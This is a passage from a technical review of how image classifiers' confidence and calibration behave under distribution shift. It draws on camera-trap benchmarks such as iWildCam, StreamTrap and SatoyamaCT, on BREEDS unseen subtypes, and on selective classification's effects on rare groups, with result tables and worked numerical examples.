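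The baseline is old and deliberately simple. It classifies whole images, and Koh and colleagues left out MegaDetector, a public detector that finds animals in camera-trap images, because its training data are not public. More recent work, such as *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), uses iWildCam to compare ways of fine-tuning CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), CLIP does poorly on iWildCam without fine-tuning and much better with it.

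Outside the benchmark, classifiers now perform far better at new locations than the baseline figures suggest. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) combines MegaDetector with a regional species classifier and reports 90.1% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.902 on datasets not used in training. Accuracy ranged only from 89.4% to 91.3% across desert, savanna and woodland. The species and images differ from those in iWildCam, so the scores are not directly comparable.

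### What each design isolates

The most important difference between BREEDS and iWildCam is whether class frequencies shift. Each BREEDS superclass is about equally common in the training, source test and target test sets, so changed class frequencies cannot explain a classifier's overconfidence on the target domain. In iWildCam, a new camera changes the background, lighting, angle and species frequencies together, and the change in frequencies alone can worsen calibration.

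For example, suppose a classifier saw ocelots and grey foxes equally often in training, and an image has features that are four times as likely for an ocelot as for a fox. The correct confidence in "ocelot" is 0.8. At a new camera where foxes outnumber ocelots nine to one, the odds become 4 × 1/9, so the correct probability is 4/13, or about 0.31. The classifier still gives 0.8 and is wrong on more than two thirds of such images, even though the animals and scenery look the same. Calibration error measured on iWildCam combines the effect of changed species frequencies with that of unfamiliar backgrounds. Pooling many cameras evens out some of the differences in frequency, but a user with one new camera gets the full effect.

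BREEDS also allows the stricter comparison that Koh and colleagues could not make. Its target domain is as large as its source domain, so researchers can both train and test on target subclasses. However, BREEDS cannot separate a subtype from its usual surroundings. Its images also come from ImageNet, whose photographers tend to centre the subject in good light.

Koh and colleagues count BREEDS among the benchmarks whose well-defined shifts suit controlled experiments, but they warn that robustness to constructed shifts may not transfer to real ones. When confidence estimates fail on BREEDS, that suggests novelty within a class is the cause. Failures on iWildCam show what users would encounter, but several things change at once, so it is unclear which change is responsible.

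### The same camera over time

In both camera-trap datasets, familiar cameras are the easy case, but the tests on them are easier than real use because the test days are scattered among the training days. An ecologist has only past images and needs the classifier to work on future ones. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamTrap, a benchmark built around this situation.

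StreamTrap contains 546 cameras from 17 datasets, each with more than 1,000 images over at least six months. The researchers divided each camera's images into intervals of about 30 days and merged intervals with fewer than 200 images. MegaDetector crops the images around the animals, with a margin of background. At each step, a model may train on all the labelled images so far and is tested on images from the next interval. Each interval's test set has the same number of images for each species, and species with fewer than ten images are analysed separately. A change in species frequencies therefore affects what the model can learn but not how much each species counts in the score.

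The starting model is BioCLIP 2, which was pretrained on images and text about living things. It can identify species "zero-shot", meaning without any training images from the site, if given a list of the species that live there. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at another 162.

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned the model on each site's own past images for 20 cameras that covered the range of zero-shot results, and performance got worse.

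| Model | Mean accuracy on 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot BioCLIP 2 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all past images | 53.2% |
| Improved fine-tuning on all past images | 82.2% |
| Improved fine-tuning on images from all intervals | 90.4% |

Shift over time is only part of the explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the zero-shot model at 214 of the 546 cameras, even when it used training images from every interval, including the future. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to imbalance between species. The two most common species make up about 71% of a camera's images on average, while the two rarest have about 49 images between them. Fine-tuning on such data makes the model favour the common species and get worse at recognising the others.

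The improved method combines two techniques. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains only small added matrices, so the model forgets less. Balanced softmax changes the training loss to:

loss = −log( n_y · exp(z_y) / Σ_c n_c · exp(z_c) )

Here z_c is the logit of class c, n_c is its number of training images and y is the true class. During training, the counts account for how common each species is, so the logits don't need to reflect it. Leaving out the counts at test time removes the advantage of the common species. In a test with images from all intervals, ordinary fine-tuning reached 85.9%, LoRA alone 86.0% and balanced softmax alone 85.1%, while LoRA combined with balanced softmax reached 90.3%.

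The gap between 82.2% and 90.4% in the table shows what the model loses by not having images from later intervals. Some of this loss comes from changes in the species present, which Jeon and colleagues measure as:

TCDS = 1/(n − 1) · Σ_j Σ_c |p_j^c − p_(j+1)^c|

TCDS stands for temporal class distribution shift, n is the number of intervals, and p_j^c is the share of species c in interval j. The score runs from 0 to 2, and half of it is the share of images whose species would have to change for one interval's mix to match the next. The paper's two examples score 0.77 and 0.12, which correspond to about 39% and 6% of the images. The score doesn't measure changes in vegetation, weather or light, so it captures only part of the shift.

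The newest model is not always the best one for the next interval, perhaps because seasons recur. On 50 cameras, improved fine-tuning averaged 79.8%. Choosing the best past or current model for each interval raised this to 86.1%, close to the 87.0% of a model trained on images from all intervals. That choice used the test labels, so the result is an upper limit and the method isn't usable in practice. The 3.9-point gain from "logit calibration" is an upper limit for the same reason. Logit calibration adds a constant to the logits of rare or absent species so that the model predicts them more often; despite its name, it doesn't recalibrate confidences.

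The zero-shot results depend on knowing which species to expect. On ten randomly chosen cameras, zero-shot accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8% when the list grew from the site's own species to all 1,096 in the benchmark. With improved fine-tuning on past images, accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 76.7%. More training data usually helped, but when the test included rare species, the model trained on images from all intervals scored 66.8%, below the zero-shot model's 73.1%, probably because it had adapted too closely to the common species.

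Jeon and colleagues also tried using confidence to guide decisions that users must make before they have labels. The mean softmax confidence at a camera correlated moderately with zero-shot accuracy, but many cameras did not fit the pattern. They then tested whether a fall in mean confidence could signal that the model needed an update. Updating improved accuracy on the next interval in half of their test cases, but the confidence rule was right about whether to update less than half the time. Its average accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 77.4% for random choices and 87.8% for a perfect rule.

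## What happens to confidence on unseen or rare subpopulations?

When a classifier is shown a kind of animal or object missing from its training data, its accuracy usually drops a lot but its confidence drops only a little. The main evidence comes from Su and colleagues' work, the first systematic study of calibration under subtype shift. When a group is rare in the training data but not absent, a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low can become more accurate overall but less accurate on that group.

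### Accuracy falls and confidence hardly follows

Su and colleagues tested each network on new images of the subtypes it had trained on and on images of held-out subtypes with the same coarse labels. They report how much each network's accuracy and mean confidence fell, and how much its ECE rose, from the first test to the second. To stay calibrated, a network that loses 30 points of accuracy should also lose about 30 points of confidence.

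The experiments used four families of data. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 come from BREEDS. IN-25 has 25 broad categories, with 383 seen subtypes from the thousand-class version of ImageNet and 3,872 unseen ones from the full collection. iNat-25 sorts 6,854 species from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, into 25 biological orders and holds out half of the species. CIFAR-100 is a low-resolution check. The five architectures are AlexNet (2012), ResNet-18, ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and ConvNeXt-T, a more recent convolutional network. In the main comparison, all five started from random weights.

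The ResNet-50 on Living-17 is a typical case. On seen subtypes, its accuracy is 89.2% and its mean confidence is 93.4%, so it is already slightly overconfident. On unseen subtypes, accuracy drops to 56.8%, but mean confidence only to 84.4%. ECE rises from 4.5 to 27.6 percentage points. The higher ECE equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on unseen subtypes, which means that the errors in the separate bins hardly cancel and the network is overconfident at practically every level of confidence.

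| Dataset (seen → unseen) | Accuracy, % | Mean confidence, % | ECE, points | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-18) | 84.7 → 44.8 | 90.9 → 78.5 | 6.2 → 33.8 | 0.894 → 0.733 |
| IN-25 | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 | 0.931 → 0.783 |
| Living-17 | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 | 0.928 → 0.748 |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 | 0.917 → 0.757 |
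| iNat-25 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 | 0.895 → 0.846 |

The table gives results for ResNet-50, except on CIFAR-100, where Su and colleagues used only small networks. Across all 22 pairs of dataset and architecture, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on CIFAR-100, IN-25 and BREEDS, and by 7 to 13 points on iNat-25. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points, and ECE rose in every pair.

The iNaturalist result is milder because the ResNet-50 loses less accuracy on unseen species, perhaps because it trained on about 137 species per order, compared with two subtypes per class in BREEDS. Its confidence does not track accuracy any better there. Confidence fell by 3.6 points while accuracy fell by 12.6, a ratio of 29%, compared with 27% on Living-17, 37% on IN-25 and 42% on Nonliving-26.

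More modern architectures did no better. The vision transformer had an ECE of 39.5 points on the unseen subtypes of Living-17 and 45.8 on those of Nonliving-26. However, it classified only 63.2% of the seen images in Nonliving-26 correctly, compared with 84.0% for the ResNet-50. Vision transformers normally need pretraining on a large collection, so this result reflects training on only 60,000 images more than it reflects the architecture.

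The choice of bins does not explain the gaps. Switching from equal-width bins to bins that hold equal numbers of images changed the gaps by at most 0.7 points, even though half of the predictions for unseen subtypes on IN-25 fall into the highest-confidence equal-width bin, where critics of equal-width bins expect trouble. The Brier score, which needs no bins, also got worse in all 22 cases. Each published figure comes from one training run, though a second run with different starting weights gave similar gaps.

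### The ranking gets worse too

Failure AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100, IN-25 and the two BREEDS tasks, and by 0.05 on iNat-25. Confidence still helps find errors on unseen subtypes, but much less than before. AURC rose from 0.014 to 0.248 on Living-17 and from 0.058 to 0.136 on iNat-25.

Much of that rise comes from the larger number of errors. The AUGRC formula can separate this effect from that of worse ranking. With the accuracies and failure AUROCs in the table, AUGRC on Living-17 rises from 0.013 to 0.155. If the failure AUROC had stayed at 0.928, AUGRC would still have reached 0.111, so lower accuracy accounts for about 70% of the increase and worse ranking for about 30%.

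Su and colleagues argue that no recalibration method, including temperature scaling, can fix the ranking. But temperature scaling can change the order of images, so their claim about that method has to be tested by measurement.

### Do networks react the same way to any loss of accuracy?

Confidence might lag behind accuracy under every kind of shift. To test this, Su and colleagues compared unseen subtypes with corrupted test images of seen ones. They used 15 standard corruptions, such as noise and blur, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, they interpolated between the levels to find the severity that lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. They then recorded how far the network's confidence had fallen at that severity and averaged over the corruptions.

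| Dataset | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unseen subtypes | Usable corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 18.6 | 10.8 | 14 |
| Living-17 | 19.0 | 8.9 | 11 |
| Nonliving-26 | 23.1 | 16.2 | 11 |
| iNat-25 | 8.3 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Mean | 17.3 | 9.9 | |

For the same loss of accuracy, corruption lowers confidence by 17.3 points on average, and unseen subtypes lower it by 9.9. Averaging over the corruptions matters because a single hand-picked one could have given almost any result. Only three corruptions are usable on iNat-25, since most reduce accuracy more at their mildest level than the unseen species do.

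The network is also overconfident on corrupted images. Accuracy falls by about 28 points on average, so overconfidence grows by about 11 points under corruption and by about 19 on unseen subtypes. The difference plausibly arises because noise or blur weakens the evidence for every class at once and so brings the logits closer together. A sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal still contains strong evidence, some of it for the wrong class.

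### Recalibration and novelty scores

Su and colleagues tried temperature scaling and vector scaling, which gives each class its own scale and offset. They fitted both on held-out images of seen subtypes. The table gives the ResNet-50's ECE in percentage points.

| Dataset | Unseen, no recalibration | Unseen, temperature | Unseen, vector | Seen, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-25 | 21.7 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
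| Living-17 | 27.6 | 19.6 | 25.3 | 2.2 |
| Nonliving-26 | 26.5 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| iNat-25 | 19.3 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 1.4 |

Temperature scaling always lowers ECE on unseen subtypes, but on Living-17 it only lowers it from 27.6 to 19.6. The improvement is largest on iNat-25, probably because the network was already overconfident on seen species there and the fitted temperature could correct that part of the error. Vector scaling has more constants to fit, and it transfers worse on three of the four datasets. Across all architectures on these four datasets, ECE after temperature scaling was still 3.3 to 19.4 points higher on unseen subtypes than on seen ones.

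A single temperature could in principle correct most of the overconfidence on unseen subtypes. When Su and colleagues fitted it on labelled images of those subtypes, they got values of about 2 to 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 on seen subtypes. This reduced ECE on unseen subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised it on seen subtypes to about 10. A developer would therefore have to recognise unfamiliar images first and apply the temperature only to them.

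The usual scores are poor at separating images of unseen subtypes from images of seen ones. Su and colleagues computed a novelty AUROC, which is the probability that a random image of an unseen subtype is scored as more novel than a random image of a seen one. The largest softmax probability reached 0.72 on IN-25 and Living-17, 0.74 on Nonliving-26 and 0.56 on iNat-25. The energy score, which combines all the logits before the softmax, did about the same. With a threshold that flags 5% of seen images, the softmax score flags 12 to 16% of unseen ones on the first three datasets and 6% on iNat-25. The weak signal is almost as strong among correctly classified images, so errors alone don't explain it.

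The third score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class centre, relative to the normal spread. Its novelty AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.47, so unseen subtypes tended to lie slightly closer to a class centre than seen ones. Su and colleagues explain that a network trained only on coarse labels isn't trained to separate the subtypes within a class. The features of a new subtype then overlap with those of familiar images, from its own class or another. This would also explain the high confidence, since nothing in the last layer marks the image as unusual.

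### Seen subtypes and pretraining

Performance on unseen subpopulations varies widely between categories, which averages don't show. On IN-25, the ResNet-50 correctly classified 96.0% of seen big cats but only 5.3% of unseen ones, for which its ECE was 80.6 points. The dataset has a separate "cat" category, which is a plausible wrong label for an unfamiliar wild cat. For dogs, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%, and ECE was 2.2 points on unseen breeds. The network had trained on 117 subtypes of dog but only three of big cat.

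Across the 25 categories, overconfidence on unseen subtypes tends to fall as the number of seen subtypes rises (rank correlation −0.82). Accuracy on the seen subtypes does not help predict overconfidence once their number is taken into account. But the number of seen subtypes is only a rough guide for any one category. Beverages and fungi each had one seen subtype, with ECEs of 33.2 and 56.3 points on unseen subtypes, while fish and vegetables each had 11, with ECEs of 7.0 and 27.5. Keeping only the half of the categories with more seen subtypes reduces average overconfidence from 21.6 points to 10.2.

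This correlation comes from one dataset, because the number of seen subtypes varies only in IN-25. Su and colleagues therefore also varied the number directly by training a ResNet-50 on one, two, three or four subtypes per category, while keeping the number of images per category constant.

| Seen subtypes per category | Accuracy on unseen, % | ECE on unseen, points | ECE on seen, points |
|---|---|---|---|
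| 1 | 26.1 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 32.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 44.4 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 25.8 | 3.2 |

This is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation, though it uses the same dataset and stops at four. If ECE is again close to confidence minus accuracy, mean confidence on unseen subtypes rose from about 59% to about 72% as variety increased. This suggests that the extra subtypes helped by making the network more accurate on unseen subtypes, not by making it less confident.

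Su and colleagues cite a possible mechanism from *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025), which analyses linear classifiers, like the last layer of a network, when there are almost as many features as images. Such a classifier can often separate its training images perfectly. On new images, the logits of each class follow a bell curve, part of which lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The training logits follow the same curve, except that the classifier has pushed this part to a safe distance on the correct side. The effect is stronger for the rare class. In a simulation where that class made up 15% of the data, the classifier had pushed more than half of the class's training points in this way, so their logits greatly overstated how well it would separate new images of the class.

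The theory applies to unseen subtypes only by analogy, because Lyu and colleagues study rare classes rather than rare subtypes within a class, and an unseen subtype has no training logits that could be too high. The theory still suggests why developers should not use the training images to judge confidence on rare groups.

Pretraining partly reduced the problem. Su and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's thousand classes and trained only a new last layer for the 25 categories of IN-25.

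| | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy, points | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Fall in confidence, points | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Rise in ECE, points | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Novelty AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance | 0.453 | 0.747 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, unseen subtypes | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Confidence lost per point of accuracy, corruption | 0.76 | 0.56 |

The pretrained network loses almost as much accuracy, but its confidence falls more. Its features also place unseen subtypes further from the familiar ones, so the Mahalanobis distance becomes useful. The contrast between corruption and unseen subtypes nearly disappears. The 0.76 does not match the earlier corruption experiment, where confidence fell 18.6 points and accuracy fell about 30, a ratio of roughly 0.6, but the contrast shrinks with either figure. The finding that confidence responds to corruption but not to new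 subtypes may therefore apply mainly to networks trained from scratch on coarse labels.

It is less clear which aspect of pretraining helps. In a control on CIFAR-100 and BREEDS, Su and colleagues trained networks from scratch to classify the seen subtypes, then froze them and added a last layer that predicts the coarse classes. This changed the ECE gap by at most three points in ten of twelve cases. Finer labels alone therefore probably don't explain the benefit, leaving ImageNet's additional images and classes as possible explanations.

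Most developers now start from a pretrained network, often one trained on far more data than ImageNet, so the figures for networks trained from scratch probably overstate the problem they face. We don't know by how much, because the pretraining test covers one architecture and one dataset. Large collections of web images also contain most common animals and objects, so a subtype missing from a developer's own training set may not be new to a network pretrained on them.

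### Why abstaining can leave a rare group behind

A network has seen at least some examples of a rare group, but it may have learned a shortcut that fails on them. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied what happens to such groups when a system answers only above a confidence threshold. One of their tasks is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed.

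The study covers two text datasets and three image datasets: the X-rays, CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour, and the misleading attribute is gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading attribute is the background. Each combination of class and attribute forms a group. The networks had standard training and never received the group labels.

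Jones and colleagues explain their results with the margin of a prediction. For two classes, they first put the softmax confidence p on an unbounded scale:

c = ½ log( p / (1 − p) )

A p of 0.5 gives zero, and 0.88 gives about 1. The margin is c if the prediction is right and −c if it is wrong. With a threshold τ, the system declines every prediction whose margin lies between −τ and τ. A higher threshold removes predictions from the middle outwards, so the accuracy of the remaining answers depends on the two tails of the distribution:

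accuracy at τ = P(margin ≥ τ) / [ P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ) ]

Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A common group makes up 90% of the images and a rare group 10%. The table shows the common group and two possible versions of the rare one.

| Group | Mean margin | Accuracy, all answered | Coverage at τ = 1 | Accuracy at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
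| Common | 1.5 | 93% | 70% | 99% |
| Rare, version A | −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |
| Rare, version B | 0.5 | 69% | 38% | 82% |

With version A, abstention raises accuracy over all answered images from 88% to 96%, but lowers it in the rare group from 40% to 32%. The centre of the rare group's curve lies below zero, so the left tail is heavier than the right, and the group's most confident predictions are wrong most often. The rare group accounts for half of all errors before abstention and 80% after it.

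Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the margins are symmetric about their mean and satisfy a mild condition on shape, as normal distributions do, abstaining more often steadily raises accuracy in groups that start at 50% or more and steadily lowers it in groups that start below 50%. On CelebA, the worst group starts below 50%, and its accuracy fell as the system abstained more. Within such a group, the failure AUROC is below 0.5, even though it may be high over the whole test set.

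The theorem does not cover every observed case. On Waterbirds and the X-rays, the worst groups start above 50% accuracy, but their margins have a long tail of confident errors. Accuracy on these groups rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, a text dataset, accuracy on the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the system answered half of all cases, while accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

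Even a group that improves can thus fall further behind. As a yardstick, Jones and colleagues imagine a system that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but draws them at random without regard to group. In the example, version B of the rare group would reach 92% under that system, compared with the actual 82%. Real classifiers fell short of the yardstick on the worst groups. Their proof gives a condition that a classifier must meet to match it:

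f_others(0) / f_worst(0) ≤ error_others / error_worst

Here f(0) is the density of margins at zero, where abstention begins, and the error rates are those when the model answers every image. In the example, the left side is 0.37 and the right side is 0.22, so the condition fails. The condition is harder to meet when the initial difference in error rates is larger.

Confidence from Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results, so the cause is not specific to the softmax. Jones and colleagues had more success with networks trained by group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group. Those networks had similar accuracies in all groups before abstention, and abstention then improved accuracy in the worst group too. But group DRO needs a group label for every training image, so it cannot target groups that nobody has identified.

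The example also shows a second disparity, since the system answers 70% of the common group and only 33% or 38% of the rare one. Whether this harms the rare group depends on whether declined cases get a careful second look or wait in a long queue. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which studies abstention as a way to limit discrimination, describes a system that hides uncertain predictions from the human decision-maker. It warns that these cases concentrate in under-represented groups. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext to avoid serving some people. They recommend breaking down results by sensitive attributes and documenting what happens to cases the system declines.

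### Does better worst-group accuracy bring better calibration?

Yang and colleagues recorded ECE alongside worst-group accuracy for their 20 training methods. Whether training that helps a group with confident errors also improves calibration differed from dataset to dataset. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, then ECE in percentage points, when group labels were available.

| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert (X-rays) |
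|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.1 / 12.9 | 62.6 / 3.3 | 50.2 / 8.6 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 / 9.1 | 89.0 / 8.0 | 74.5 / 21.1 |
| LISA (blends images across groups) | 88.7 / 5.4 | 86.5 / 7.7 | 75.6 / 21.5 |
| DFR (retrains the last layer on balanced data) | 91.0 / 7.1 | 90.4 / 8.9 | 71.7 / 39.5 |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy and ECE improve together. On CelebA and CheXpert, the methods that raise worst-group accuracy make ECE two to five times as large. Yang and colleagues write that ECE is negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy and call this a trade-off. But lower ECE is better, so a negative correlation would mean that the two improve together. That is true on Waterbirds, while CelebA and CheXpert do show a trade-off.

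Group proportions probably explain much of the difference. These methods train the network as if all groups or classes were about equally common. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that bird type and background are close to independent in the Waterbirds evaluation images, so a network that ignores the background gains on both measures. In CelebA, one hair colour is much rarer than the other in the test set as well as the training set, so a network trained on balanced groups predicts the rarer colour too often and too confidently. With group DRO, the lower of the two classes' precisions fell from 76.4% to 61.5%.

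These ECE values pool all test images, so they mostly describe the common groups. Yang and colleagues also combined X-rays from two hospital systems into a dataset where pneumonia is very rare. A network trained on it with the standard method predicted "no pneumonia" for every image, so its accuracy averaged over the two classes was 50.0% and its worst-group accuracy was zero. Its average accuracy over all images was still 98.3%, and its ECE was only 0.3 points.

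Living-17 gives the strangest result. Standard training had an average accuracy of 28.2% and an ECE of 53.5 points. DFR had almost the same accuracy, 29.0%, but an ECE of only 3.4. A training loss called LDAM, which demands larger margins for rare classes, had an accuracy of 24.7% and an ECE of 9.7. (The 27.7% that the main comparison lists as worst-group accuracy for standard training also appears to be an average, since the worst class scored 8.7% in the closely related run with group labels.)

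A network can have low ECE on unseen subtypes because its confidence is low on all images, rather than because it drops on unfamiliar ones. This is clearly the case for LDAM. On another dataset, which swaps the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, it was right 88.0% of the time with an ECE of 48.3 points, and only underconfidence can produce such a large error at that accuracy. Whether the same is true of DFR is unclear without its ECE on the seen subtypes of Living-17. These networks were also much less accurate on unseen subtypes than those of Su and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 classified 56.8% of such images correctly.

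A low ECE is also a poor reason to choose one version of a network over another. Yang and colleagues compared 14 rules for deciding when to stop training if the validation images have no group labels. Stopping at the lowest validation ECE was the worst rule, with worst-group accuracy on average 17.9 points below that of the best possible choice. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class reduced the gap to 2.4 points.

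## What happens to confidence at new camera locations?

Jaeger and colleagues found that moving to new cameras in iWildCam barely changed a classifier's overall accuracy, calibration or failure detection. All three got much worse under the two other shifts they tested, which were unseen subtypes in the BREEDS task Entity-13 and a new hospital in Camelyon17, the WILDS tumour-detection task. But other camera-trap datasets show large losses at new locations, so the iWildCam result doesn't mean that location shift is harmless.

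### iWildCam compared with BREEDS and Camelyon17

The table gives results for a ResNet-50 using the largest softmax probability as its confidence. In each cell, the first figure is for the in-distribution test and the second is for the shifted one. AUGRC is calculated here from the accuracy and failure AUROC.

| Dataset and shift | Accuracy, % | Failure AUROC | ECE, points | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
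| iWildCam, new cameras | 76.2 → 73.2 | 0.891 → 0.903 | 14 → 11 | 0.062 → 0.070 | 0.048 → 0.055 |
| BREEDS Entity-13, unseen subtypes | 92.7 → 63.6 | 0.938 → 0.780 | 3 → 22 | 0.008 → 0.175 | 0.007 → 0.117 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 94.0 → 73.9 | 0.892 → 0.712 | 1 → 14 | 0.010 → 0.143 | 0.008 → 0.090 |

At new cameras, the network makes slightly more errors, but its confidence is slightly better at ranking them below correct predictions, and its ECE falls. The two areas still rise a little because they also depend on the number of errors. On Camelyon17 and BREEDS, accuracy falls by 20 points or more and the ranking gets worse.

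Jaeger and colleagues don't report mean confidence, but it can be estimated if ECE is close to mean confidence minus accuracy, as it was for Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 on unseen subtypes. By this estimate, mean confidence fell from about 90% to 84% on iWildCam, from 96% to 86% on BREEDS and from 95% to 88% on Camelyon17. These drops are fairly similar, but accuracy fell by 3, 29 and 20 points respectively. If the estimate is right, calibration held up on iWildCam mainly because accuracy did, rather than because the network was unusually good at recognising unfamiliar scenes.

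A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet showed the same contrast. Its ECE fell from 19 to 17 points on iWildCam but rose from 2 to 21 on BREEDS and from 0 to 14 on Camelyon17. It was also slightly more accurate at new cameras (74.0%) than at familiar ones (72.8%). But a version trained with dropout lost 8.3 points of accuracy at new cameras, and its ECE rose from 20 to 22 points, so the small drop in accuracy on iWildCam depends partly on how the network was trained.

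These are older models, and Jaeger and colleagues say that their ResNet-50 isn't state of the art. The comparison is useful because it applies one protocol to three kinds of shift, but current classifiers may be much more accurate and have different calibration errors.

### Why iWildCam behaves differently

The network is already badly calibrated at familiar cameras, so it has less good calibration to lose at new ones. Its ECE at familiar cameras is 14 points, compared with 3 on BREEDS and 1 on Camelyon17.

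Accuracy at the familiar cameras is also an unreliable point of comparison. In the WILDS baseline, it differed by 6.8 points between the validation and test images from those cameras, more than it dropped at new cameras in either study. Jaeger and colleagues used the same test images from the familiar cameras, except for 1,000 that they set aside for validation.

Overall figures can also hide losses on rare species. At new cameras, the WILDS baseline's macro F1 fell about four times as much as its accuracy. The published ECE pools all classes, so it doesn't show whether confidence on rare species became less reliable.

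A change in the mix of images could hide a serious loss. Suppose a classifier handles empty frames well and animals badly, and the new cameras record more empty frames. The figures below are invented, and every image in a group has the same confidence.

| | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Share of empty frames | 25% | 50% |
| Accuracy and confidence on empty frames | 95%, 97% | 95%, 97% |
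| Accuracy and confidence on animals | 70%, 88% | 52%, 72% |
| Overall accuracy | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| ECE | 14 points | 11 points |
| Failure AUROC | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Accuracy on animals falls by 18 points, and overconfidence on them grows from 18 points to 20. Yet overall accuracy falls by less than 3 points, and both ECE and failure AUROC improve, because more of the correct predictions are now confident ones on empty frames. These accuracies and ECEs are close to the real ones, but that doesn't prove the same thing happened on iWildCam. Finding out would require separate results for empty frames and for each species.

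Nearly every confidence score that Jaeger and colleagues tried, including scores that work in very different ways, ranked errors better at new cameras than at familiar ones. This suggests that the improvement comes from the test images rather than the softmax. The simplest explanation is that the new cameras have a larger share of images for which it is easy to tell whether the prediction is right or wrong.

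The number of training cameras may also matter. iWildCam has 243 training cameras in several countries, so a new camera may resemble some in the training set. Beery and colleagues trained on only ten sites, and their error rate on whole images more than doubled at new sites. A benefit from more cameras would parallel the finding that networks trained on more subtypes are less overconfident on unseen ones. But the two camera-trap datasets differ in many other ways, and neither study varied the number of cameras.

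A later study by Roschewitz and colleagues weakly supports the view that calibration errors on iWildCam are similar at familiar and new cameras. If the errors are similar, a correction that helps in one setting should also help in the other. The study names five datasets, including Entity-30, Living-17 and Camelyon17, on which methods that improve calibration under shift tend to worsen it in-distribution, and iWildCam is not one of them.

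### SatoyamaCT: region, placement, light and new species

A newer benchmark, *SATOYAMACT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026), shows that failure detection can get much worse at new locations. It contains 12,642 cropped images of animals from camera traps in three Japanese regions where farmland and forest mix. About 76% are infrared images taken at night. The main classifier has to distinguish five species: sika deer, raccoon dog, wild boar, Japanese macaque and Japanese hare. It adds one trained layer to BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP 2.

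The benchmark has four tests. The first holds out a whole region, and the second holds out one camera position within the Wakayama region. In the third, the classifier is trained on daytime images of deer and tested on night images, or the reverse. The fourth checks whether confidence can separate the five species the classifier was trained on from other species.

| Region | Accuracy, % | ECE, points | AURC | Accuracy at 50% coverage, % | AUROC for new species |
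|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mie | 83.9 | 5.4 | 0.036 | 98.7 | 0.964 |
| Shizuoka | 81.6 | 6.5 | 0.041 | 98.6 | 0.844 |
| Wakayama | 59.3 | 7.8 | 0.192 | 81.5 | 0.663 |

In every column except the last, the results come from classifiers trained on the other two regions. Wakayama's AURC is about five times that of Mie. To separate out the effect of ranking, we can rescale AURC so that 0 is a perfect ordering of the same errors and 1 is a random one. Mie then scores 0.15, Shizuoka 0.14 and Wakayama 0.31. Ranking in Wakayama is about as poor as on unseen BREEDS subtypes, where the ResNet-50's score rises from 0.08 to 0.34. At iWildCam's new cameras, the ResNet-50's score goes from 0.15 to 0.13.

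Abstention still helps at new camera locations, where accuracy rises from 59.3% to 81.5% when the system classifies only half of the images. But some errors will remain at almost any confidence threshold, because the classifier labelled some hares, boars and raccoon dogs as deer with a confidence of 0.97 to 0.99.

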